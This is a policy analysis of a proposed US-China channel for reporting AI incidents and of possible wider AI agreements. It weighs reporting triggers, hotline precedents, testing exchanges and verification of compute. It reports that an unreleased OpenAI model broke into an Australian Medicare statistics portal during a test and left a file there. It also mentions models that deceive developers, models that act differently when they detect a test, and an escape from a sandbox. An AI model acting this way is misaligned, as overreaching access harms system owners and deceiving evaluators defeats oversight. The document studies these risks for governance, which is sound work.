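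| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Incidents ranked "relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of a million people's personal data |

The Chinese deadlines look much stricter, but they apply to whoever runs the network that suffers the harm. A Chinese company whose AI agent broke into a foreign network would not clearly have to report it.

The American laws require the developer to report incidents, but only severe ones. California's law covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. It would probably not cover an agent that quietly read files in a foreign ministry. California may share what companies report with the federal government but does not have to.

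If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital might have to tell the Chinese authorities within hours, while the agent's developer might not have to tell anyone. Beijing would know about the intrusion, but Washington, which could get an explanation from the developer, might not. The channel therefore has to let each government ask about incidents as well as warn of them.

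China is further along than the United States in deciding how to rank AI incidents. Its cybersecurity standards body published guidelines in September 2025 that sort incidents involving generative AI services into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. Severity depends partly on the importance of the service and the size of the business losses, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Karson and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that China's national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

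Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argue that the two governments should not wait until their domestic systems are ready, because negotiating a channel will also take time. That seems right, since companies can report voluntarily before any law obliges them to. But a government can only pass on incidents it has heard about, so without domestic reporting duties the channel would depend on companies volunteering bad news about themselves.

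### Deciding whether to notify

In talks with China in September, the United States proposed reporting AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The scenarios discussed included uncontrollable agents, cyberattacks and non-state actors using advanced AI, according to NTN24's *Estados Unidos y China abren un canal para incidentes de IA*. The two governments have not yet defined an incident, and the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

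Specialists have proposed more exact triggers:

- Triolo expects one to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in the other country.
- Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on grave physical or economic damage, for example when an AI system launches a cyberattack by accident and a hospital has to close.
- Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse.
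- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants word to reach both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure.

Triolo's test is the easiest to apply early, because a company can establish that its agent entered a system long before anyone has assessed the damage. It would also produce the most notices. Chan's test would produce few, but it would miss an agent that remained in a power company's network without breaking anything, and discovering such an agent could frighten a government into retaliating. The governments could combine the two tests by reporting any serious harm, plus any unauthorised access to government systems or critical infrastructure, even if harmless.

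Incidents involving nuclear command need a separate rule. If an AI agent interfered with a missile warning system, officials could not spend two days assessing how serious the incident was, because the other side's leader might have only minutes to decide whether an attack was under way. They would have to notify the other side as soon as they suspected interference, and send corrections later.

Xiao would use the channel to report software vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour by frontier models as well as incidents, so that one government could warn the other before anything had gone wrong. Such warnings would clearly be useful to Chinese officials worried about Mythos. American officials would be much less willing to send them, because unrepaired flaws could be used to break into systems.

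### Accidents and deliberate attacks

Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A government has good reason to report an accident, since the report may prevent retaliation, but no reason to report an attack it ordered. Karson and Koh would therefore limit the channel to shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control, stolen models and misuse by non-state actors. Governments would deal with clearly hostile state acts outside the channel.

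Officials often cannot sort incidents this way while they are happening. A government could also hack the other country on purpose and then blame a runaway agent. No channel can rule this out, but a notice can include claims that the other side can check. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a useful rule in a 1971 treaty on nuclear accidents. Each promised to inform the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The side that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless.

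The equivalent for AI would be to shut the agent down and tell the other government exactly when. If the intrusion stops at that moment, the claim that it was an accident becomes more believable, and if it continues, the claim is no longer credible. Stopping does not prove that the intrusion was accidental, because a spy who already has the files can stop too.

For a criminal attack, the useful information is who was using the model. A company that runs a closed model can close the attacker's account and hand over the records. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on a rented server, although China could still say which company released it and what it can do.

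### Sending the warning

The two governments can already communicate through a hotline between their leaders, a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries, and their embassies. According to Karson and Koh, a call on the defence link needs 48 hours' notice. The people who answer these lines are also not trained to judge what an AI agent has done.

Karson and Koh would put the new channel in civilian agencies, because Beijing tends to suspend military contacts first when relations worsen. They suggest that the State Department run the US side, with technical support from CAISI. The department already runs a centre for exchanging nuclear notifications with other governments. A State Department official directs that centre, with a military officer as deputy, and the deputy for the AI version could come from CAISI. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration,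 or that regulator could lead so that warnings reach engineers sooner.

This design leaves out the US Treasury, whose secretary negotiated the channel. Bessent would have to hand the channel to other departments or build a technical staff, which the Treasury lacks. Xiao suggests starting smaller, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, and formalizing them later. That would require little more than a list of contacts on each side and staff on duty at night.

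The first message also has to be short enough to send before anyone knows all the facts. It could identify the model and the affected systems, give the time of the incident, and state whether the agent is still running and what the company has done to stop it. It does not need to explain how the agent got in. Officials could agree on a form in English and Chinese beforehand, and Karson and Koh suggest adapting existing ones, such as a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

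### The reply

The receiving government first has to confirm that it got the notice. It then has to find the owner of the affected system, check that system's records against the notice and tell the other side what it found. Someone also needs the authority to disconnect a network. Asia Society warns that without agencies that can set thresholds and follow through, an endorsement from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

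After the emergency, both sides could compare records and work out why one of them was slow. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, would make this review one of four functions of a standing body modelled on the maritime military consultations. The other three are agreeing on definitions, exchanging information routinely and writing the notification procedures. Incidents involving military AI in the physical world would go through existing defence channels.

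### The Australian breach as a test

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a portal that holds statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the model to research medical spending in an internal test. The model retrieved public and non-public files, including aggregate statistics and internal file names, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patient records.

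The Australian dates in the table come from Information Age, which used documents that the government released to parliament. The last column is a hypothetical in which the portal belonged to a Chinese ministry.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a US-China channel would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | Nothing could have helped, because nobody had noticed |
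| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | A duty to tell Washington within days |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | A named contact and a message that staff could authenticate |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | People on duty at all hours |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, tells the signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | Technical details from OpenAI, passed on by Washington |
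| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | A rule on when leaders must know |

OpenAI took 84 days to send its email, according to a calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. It did not notice the breach for about the first 55 days, and it spent the other 29 "validating and investigating the facts", in the company's words to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

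A channel could have shortened only the 29 days. With a 72-hour reporting deadline like New York's and two more days for Washington to assess the case, Beijing could have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier than Australia did. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, OpenAI would have had to tell the authorities by 27 August. But probably neither state law would have applied, because New York's was not yet in force, nobody was hurt, and there is no public sign that the model deceived OpenAI. Washington would have had to rely on the company to volunteer the news.

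The specialists' triggers also give different answers:

| Proposed trigger | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | No |
| Possible effect on national security (US proposal) | Unclear |
| Effect on nuclear command or similar systems (Sisson) | No |

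The agency's own staff rated the impact as low, which was technically defensible. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles still called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it with OpenAI's chief executive. If a friendly government reacted this way to the loss of some statistics, Chinese leaders would hardly be calmer about an American model entering one of their ministries. A reporting threshold based only on damage would have left them uninformed about such a breach.

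The breach also shows how an emailed warning can fail. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, said the inbox attracted hoaxes and staff looked at it once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. OpenAI offered in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

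### What earlier hotlines and agreements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct teletype line the next year. They preferred text to voice because written messages are harder to misunderstand and give translators more time.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a US ship that had been attacked. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. The United States and China would use an AI channel in the same way, to explain something the other side can already see.

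The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to send routine notices as well. Under a 1988 agreement, each gave the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and landing area. Their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers passed on the notices. Regular messages keep equipment working and staff in practice, and Karson and Koh recommend non-emergency exchanges for the same reason.

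A notice still has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia and other countries that it would launch a scientific rocket, but nobody passed the message to the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be a missile, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin.

The Soviet Union did not announce the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl for nearly three days, and did so only after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In response to this delay, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion. Both the United States and China are parties. A government must immediately notify any country that a radioactive release could affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident, but reporting accidents with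 nuclear weapons is voluntary.

The convention covers releases that could cross a border and matter for safety there. That threshold would suit AI incidents fairly well, but the convention's binding form would not suit Washington. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). AI incidents could also be harder to detect independently. Instruments in Sweden picked up the Chernobyl fallout whatever Moscow said, but an AI agent may leave nothing that its victim can recognise as foreign, or even as AI.

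The record of US-Chinese hotlines is worse. According to Karson and Koh, calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence link went unused during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

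The closest precedent for an AI channel is the cybercrime dialogue, with its own hotline, that Barack Obama and Xi agreed to in 2015. Officials were to use the hotline when one government was unhappy with how the other had handled a request for help. The dialogue met three times under Obama, and a successor met once under Trump in 2017 and then lapsed.

Chinese officials probably left the calls unanswered partly because nobody who could answer had permission to speak. Beijing's ministries normally agree on a position before anyone speaks for the government. A channel could work around this by letting a duty officer confirm that a message has arrived and requiring clearance only for a reply. But in 2023 Beijing was also ignoring calls to express displeasure, and no procedure can prevent that.

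China has sometimes sent notices when it saw a benefit. In September 2024 it gave Washington some advance warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although no agreement between the two countries required it.

### Secrets, false alarms and blame

The most practical objection is that reports would leak secrets. A notice could reveal that a company has an unreleased model with certain abilities, as OpenAI's did in Australia, or point to a flaw that nobody has fixed. China requires companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so an American company would assume that Chinese security agencies see whatever Beijing receives. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

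Describing incidents by their effects avoids much of this leakage. The 1988 missile notices gave a date and two areas on a map but nothing about the warhead. An AI notice could likewise leave out how the agent got in until the owner had fixed the flaw. Some information would still leak, and unevenly, because under Bessent's November version of the channel each country reports on its own models, and the strongest unreleased models are American.

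False alarms become a problem when there are many of them. OpenAI published six reports of misbehaving models on a single day in September, and if every laboratory sent such cases to the other government, the people on duty would soon stop reading them closely. The governments could keep the urgent line for a few kinds of incident and put the rest in a regular summary. They would also have to treat early notices as provisional, because a mistaken warning that the sender withdraws the next day does far less harm than a correct one that arrives a month late.

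The fear of blame is harder to address. Reporting an incident is close to admitting fault, and Australia's response to OpenAI shows the possible consequences. The prime minister publicly criticised the company at the United Nations, and a task force began to examine whether it had broken the law. Bessent has also blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks in general, so Chinese officials might expect him to use their own reports against them.

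Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and bar discussion of who was responsible. The governments could also agree not to publish a notice without the sender's consent. The receiving side may want this too, since the Australian agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI for the same promise while his staff checked the breach. Officials would follow such rules more reliably than presidents, and neither leader would lose much by breaking them once.

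Staying silent is also risky, because the victim may find the agent anyway. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. A rival that found an American agent in its networks after weeks of official silence would have good reason to call it an attack.

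## What a wider understanding on AI could contain

The incident channel is the only practical arrangement on AI that both governments have announced in writing. Specialists have proposed many others, from a common definition of "frontier model" to a joint pause in development. Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked 13 people to rate the feasibility and value of 12 possible topics, each on a scale of 1 to 5. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China. The other six take part in Track 2 meetings on AI safety.

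The former officials thought a dialogue was more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and came from Kimmel's own contacts and referrals, but the difference is believable because several of the dialogues that US officials ran with Beijing collapsed over events unrelated to their subject.

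### A shared definition of "frontier model"

Triolo expected the governments to start with terminology, which aisafetychina lists among the subjects that Xiao Qian of CISS wants them to discuss. The simplest definition would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a set number of operations, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. Any such limit also goes out of date, because better algorithms let a laboratory build an equally capable model with less computing.

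The other option is to define frontier models by what they can do. Washington's June executive order takes this approach, but its benchmark is classified, so US officials would have to declassify it or write a public version before sharing the definition. Chinese regulators would need a new legal category, since their binding rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of the model's abilities. Each side could check the other's open-weight models by downloading and testing them. Closed models are harder to check, and the strongest of them are American.

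Each government would probably suspect the other of choosing a self-serving definition. Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* forecasts that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026. A high computing threshold would therefore cover mostly American models, while a low one would include many Chinese ones. For a first exchange, officials could avoid the problem by keeping a list of named models and revising it at each meeting. They would need a formula only if a later rule depended on one.

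### Exchanging methods for testing models

Bessent said in November that he expected an exchange on testing, and specialists in both countries support one. MacCarthy and Schonander would start with three dangers: models that help with cyberattacks, models that help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors, such as defective code, that could badly damage critical infrastructure.

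Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment named two practical problems at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). One is how to test a model that may behave differently once it detects the test. The other is how to build a sandbox, a sealed test environment, that the model cannot leave. The sandbox problem is urgent after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a safety exercise, according to VOA.

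The two countries could bring different things to the exchange. The table's information on Chinese rules draws on an interview in The Indian Express with Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary federal reviews before release | Compulsory security assessments and filing for some services before launch |
| What brings a model under review | The company submits it | The company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |
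| Main subject | Hacking ability | Content, training data and algorithms |
| Extreme risks, such as models that deceive evaluators | Research by companies and CAISI | The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, guidance without legal force |

Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that American research on extreme risks has deeper roots, while Chinese regulators have more experience running a compulsory system, which they have done without dramatically slowing innovation. He does not want Washington to copy that system, which began as a way to control information online, but he says American officials could learn how Chinese regulators register models and how experts from companies and universities write the technical standards.

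Washington would have to let CAISI describe its methods to a rival, and Beijing would have to send regulators and laboratory researchers and let them speak freely. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries, because researchers fear that taking part could make later travel harder or cause political trouble for their employers.

Each side could learn something about the other's competence, even without inspections. Sheehan writes that the Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously, but that a technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought hard about it. American researchers could also take a test that Chinese colleagues described, run it on a published Chinese model and compare the results.

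A good test for a harmful ability can teach people how to build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability, and would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. Singer would withhold specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. Withholding it limits what the exchange can achieve, because the most useful tests for biological weapons probably depend on that knowledge. Tests for loss of control reveal less and look like a better place to start.

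### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

Bessent named this aim in May, and Xiao calls it the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. It also did well in Kimmel's poll, where three of the four topics that scored highest on feasibility and value combined were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, and risks specific to non-state actors.

Some measures would not involve AI models. One proposal in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* is a first agreement on screening synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order would compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and refuse suspicious ones, whichever AI model had helped the customer. Each government would have to require this of its own suppliers, and could check the other's suppliers by placing disguised test orders if both governments agreed to allow them.

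Xiao also proposes a voluntary "negative list" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both governments consider unacceptable, and an agreed list of protected infrastructure. Other steps need no agreement. For example, the US Treasury has been working with the 11 largest American banks to repair weaknesses that models like Mythos could exploit, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

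A promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models would do more to keep them from criminals. It would also be easy to check, since anyone can see what a company has published. But Zhao says that simply releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service under Chinese rules, so Beijing would probably need a new rule. The United States does not limit such releases either.

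MacCarthy and Schonander think Washington would be wrong to press for this. Chinese companies publish almost all their models, partly to embed them in other countries' technology, and Beijing would see the request as an attempt to hold back its industry. They propose working with Chinese researchers to make open models harder to misuse, a technical problem nobody has solved. Their plan is more realistic for 2027, but it would not stop the release of a dangerous model before researchers found a solution. China's draft export limits on hacking tools show that Beijing may restrict some of these capabilities for its own reasons.

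### Parallel rules for laboratories

Sheehan calls his wider proposal "AI safety in parallel". Each government would adopt rules for its own laboratories for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would explain their rules to each other. Yuyuantantian's demand in August that American companies face the same rules resembles this proposal, but it made American action a condition for talking.

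The rules could cover how laboratories develop models as well as how they release them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each laboratory, with the same access to training as an employee. He has also proposed checkpoints that take effect when a model shows specified dangerous abilities. No US federal law requires these measures. Chinese regulators can inspect a service's training data and algorithms, but their rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role during development. Washington would need legislation or firmer commitments from companies, and Beijing would have to extend its rules beyond services offered to the public to cover research.

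Each government could read the other's laws but could not easily tell whether companies obeyed them. Published reports from evaluators would help, though neither side would let the other's citizens do the evaluating.

Amodei's essay gives Beijing reason for suspicion because it combines slower development with blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal alongside its safety benefits. Parallel rules partly avoid this problem, since neither country would have to accept a text the other had written. They might suit Trump, who said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA.

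A government can quickly drop rules it has not promised to keep, as the sudden changes in US policy on Mythos and Fable showed. Sheehan replies that a government will not carry out safety measures well if it adopts them as a reluctant concession. He accepts that parallel action may not be enough.

### AI in nuclear command and other military decisions

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither government has published the wider military promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen. In the Tsinghua volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao suggests dividing nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identifying what AI could get wrong at each, and agreeing on red lines. One red line might be that no leader receives a warning of attack based on an AI system alone. He proposes later extending the principle of human control to other strategic weapons.

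Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said specialists still lack concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war. Track 2 groups have practised with fictional crises for years, so they could help write these scenarios before officers negotiate over them.

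Each president would have to turn the red lines into orders for the armed forces. These orders would slow the forces down, and Liao says the Chinese military wants speed from AI. Neither country could check much of the other's compliance, since a missile launcher looks the same whatever software its commanders use. Each could read the other's published doctrine and perhaps compare how officers from both countries behave in joint exercises.

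McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear weapons a "class of one" and sees no other military field where the two countries would willingly give up AI's advantages. His argument is strong for drones and air defence, where a slower system may lose the battle, but weaker for nuclear warning, because a country that double-checks its own alarms is safer even if its rival does not. Sun also advises against rushing into substantive military talks and would deepen the nuclear consensus first.

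### Limits on the pace of development

The most ambitious idea is for both countries to temporarily stop building stronger models. Under Plan A, from the US forecasting group AI Futures Project, Washington and Beijing would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 with models at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, and train models only in audited facilities.

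*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long such a pause could last. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and ideas leaked from the leader. The leaked ideas close about 11 per cent of the remaining gap each month. They supply 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but contribute less as it catches up. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, twice its starting lag.

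The difficulty comes from chips. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding them during the pause, so that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that began later would have more chips and would cover the same gap faster:

| Months into the pause | Time the follower would need to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months |

The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out the pause from the start. Joint commitments to safety research delay that point to month 25.5. By comparison, Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

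These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project, including a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed, which Gan treats as the top of a range. The mechanism is more useful than the dates. It implies that a pause on training would last longer if the two countries also stopped adding chips, though that condition would make a pause much harder to agree on.

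A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so a pause is hardest to monitor when the two sides are nearly equal. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

Neither government shows any interest in a pause. In June Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Kimmel expects Beijing to see a pause as a covert way to contain its rise, and compares China's position on AI with its nuclear build-up, where it prefers to reach parity before negotiating. Supporters of a pause can answer that both countries would gain, since in Gan's model each is better off if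 both pause than if both race. But racing remains a stable outcome in the model, because neither side gains by stopping alone.

### What one country can check from outside

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides verification into three tasks: finding the chips, showing that nobody is using them for a large training run, and proving that a tested model is the one in use. A government can do part of the first task without entering the other country's facilities.

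Satellite images reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the evidence gets weaker for smaller sites, measuring size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Chips at the site | Power | What a satellite might see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
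| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Electricity records have the same weakness. By one estimate, the world has at most about 1,300 data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 chips unless the owner hides them, but cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

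Following chips from the factory is more promising than searching for buildings. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after more work. A register based on factories outside China would also miss Chinese-made chips, so Beijing would have to admit inspectors to its own plants.

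It is harder to learn what the chips are doing. Power use and network traffic offer clues, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that these would catch a well-resourced state trying to cheat. They prefer methods that require access:

- Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results.
- Engineers could limit the data flowing between groups of chips, so that each group could answer users' questions but not join a large training run.
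- Sealed processors could record each chip's activity without revealing its secrets. The two authors think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

Most of the methods they describe need years of further research. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any group of chips that inspectors cannot be confident about, and to let inspectors confirm that the chips stay off.

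Proving which model a company tested is simple if its weights are public. For a closed model, both sides could approve the test code and run it in a protected part of a chip that hides the model from the tester. Scher and Thiergart warn that the protections on existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined government, and that tests still cannot establish many important properties.

### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

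In September 2015 Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The understanding did not cover other spying or provide for inspections. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it committed both sides to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to cooperate in investigations.

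The best evidence on what followed the promise is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its customers. *Redline Drawn* covers the activity, from early 2013 to mid-2016, of 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. The Christian Science Monitor reported a fall from 60 intrusions in February 2013 to a handful. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and after it 13 groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan.

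FireEye's analysts attributed the change to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The US had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and the press reported days before the summit that it was preparing sanctions. A writer for the legal publication Lawfare gave the promise more credit, describing a steady decline before it and a rapid decline in theft from American targets afterwards.

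Other observers were more doubtful. One specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that the sample was too small to show a trend. CFR noted that hackers might have become harder to detect, and that a senior US prosecutor had described the attacks as fewer but more focused. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, reported nearly three times as many Chinese attacks on Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries in early 2016. Some former officials told MIT Technology Review that Beijing's leaders might never have cared much about purely commercial theft. In June 2016 a senior Obama administration official was still not ready to say China was fully complying, according to Fortune (2016).

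According to Asia Times, the US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that China had breached the understanding by continuing to steal commercial secrets through hacking. The promise probably reinforced a decline in such theft that sanctions and indictments had helped to start, but it did not last. Its wording made violations hard to prove because, as Kimmel points out, neither side trusts the other to judge "intent".

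Washington could at least observe some of the results, because the break-ins left traces on American computers. Breaking a promise about AI-enabled attacks would leave similar evidence, but a secret training run or a skipped safety test would leave evidence only in the country that broke the promise.

The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Biological Weapons Convention to argue against signing any agreement of this kind. The Soviet Union started a huge secret weapons programme immediately after signing, while the countries that complied had limited theirs. The warning applies mainly to promises that require real sacrifice. Washington said it did not steal secrets for American companies, so it gave up very little in 2015, and China's violations left it no worse off.

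### Whether to bargain over chips, distillation and open models

Most American specialists want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. Sheehan says Washington should walk away if Beijing offers to cooperate on safety only in return for chips. Kimmel notes that economic negotiators already discuss the controls. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington, for its part, should not use safety talks to restrict the abilities of Chinese models.

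Chinese specialists see less of a boundary. The Fudan researchers treat chips as a test of American sincerity. Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, accepts talks limited to high-risk subjects but warns that security must not become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. If Washington alone decides which restrictions count as security measures, leaving chips off the agenda favours the United States.

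It makes sense to keep chip export controls out of an exchange on testing or an agreement on DNA screening. Those measures help both countries whichever chips China can buy, and adding chips to the negotiations would delay them. A limit on the pace of AI development would be harder to separate from export controls, because its inspectors would count chips. McGuire says Chinese companies obtain American chips through smuggling and rent others abroad. Beijing would be unlikely to declare smuggled chips to the government that is trying to seize them, so a pause would need some settlement on export controls first.

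Distillation raises both a commercial question and a safety one. Trade negotiators can argue about who may profit from a model's outputs, while testers could examine whether published Chinese models keep the safeguards of the models they were distilled from.

Commerce and safety are harder to separate for open-weight models, because any limit on publishing them affects both. The fairest approach would be to give American and Chinese models the same test before release. This would still affect China more as long as Chinese companies publish more of their strongest models than American companies do.

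### How much is attainable

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular exchanges between technical experts, without negotiation. They rule out a treaty and even shared norms as goals for now, but think red lines might come later if trust grows. Kyle Chan of Brookings would begin with "selective sharing", such as discussing incidents that are already public.

Xiao and Sun also call for narrow cooperation, but theirs would cover more. Xiao wants a joint technical working group, scenario exercises and the negative list of cyber activities, and Sun wants red lines in nuclear command. These steps would require the two governments to reach an agreement, which MacCarthy and Schonander don't expect in the next phase. The Tsinghua proposals still don't include a slowdown by either country.

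McGuire doubts that any agreement limiting China's AI is possible while Beijing thinks it can catch up. He would tighten export controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24 months, to give Beijing a reason to accept limits on both countries. In October he said that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allowed, though he thought dialogue could still help each side understand the risks.

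Beijing has not yet made a promise on AI that requires a significant sacrifice, which supports McGuire's view of such promises. His case for tighter controls is less convincing, because the gap between US and Chinese benchmark scores narrowed during 2026 while controls were in force. He blames loopholes, and the November limits on renting chips abroad will test part of that claim. Tighter controls could also lead Beijing to postpone even the technical exchange he considers useful.

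The ratings below are judgements based on this evidence, on the assumption that relations stay roughly as they were in late 2026 and that neither country admits the other's inspectors.

| Term | Ease of agreement | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of "frontier model" | Moderate; a list of names is easier than a formula | Easy for open-weight models, hard for closed ones |
| Exchange of testing methods | Fairly easy | Moderate; each side can rerun tests on published models |
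| DNA screening | Fairly easy | Moderate, if both allow test orders |
| Limits on publishing dangerous models | Hard; China would bear most of the cost | Easy; publication is visible |
| Parallel rules for laboratories | Easy if each country writes its own | Easy for laws, hard for compliance |
| Detailed limits on AI in nuclear command | Moderate | Very hard |
| Limits on other military AI | Hard beyond a general principle | Very hard |
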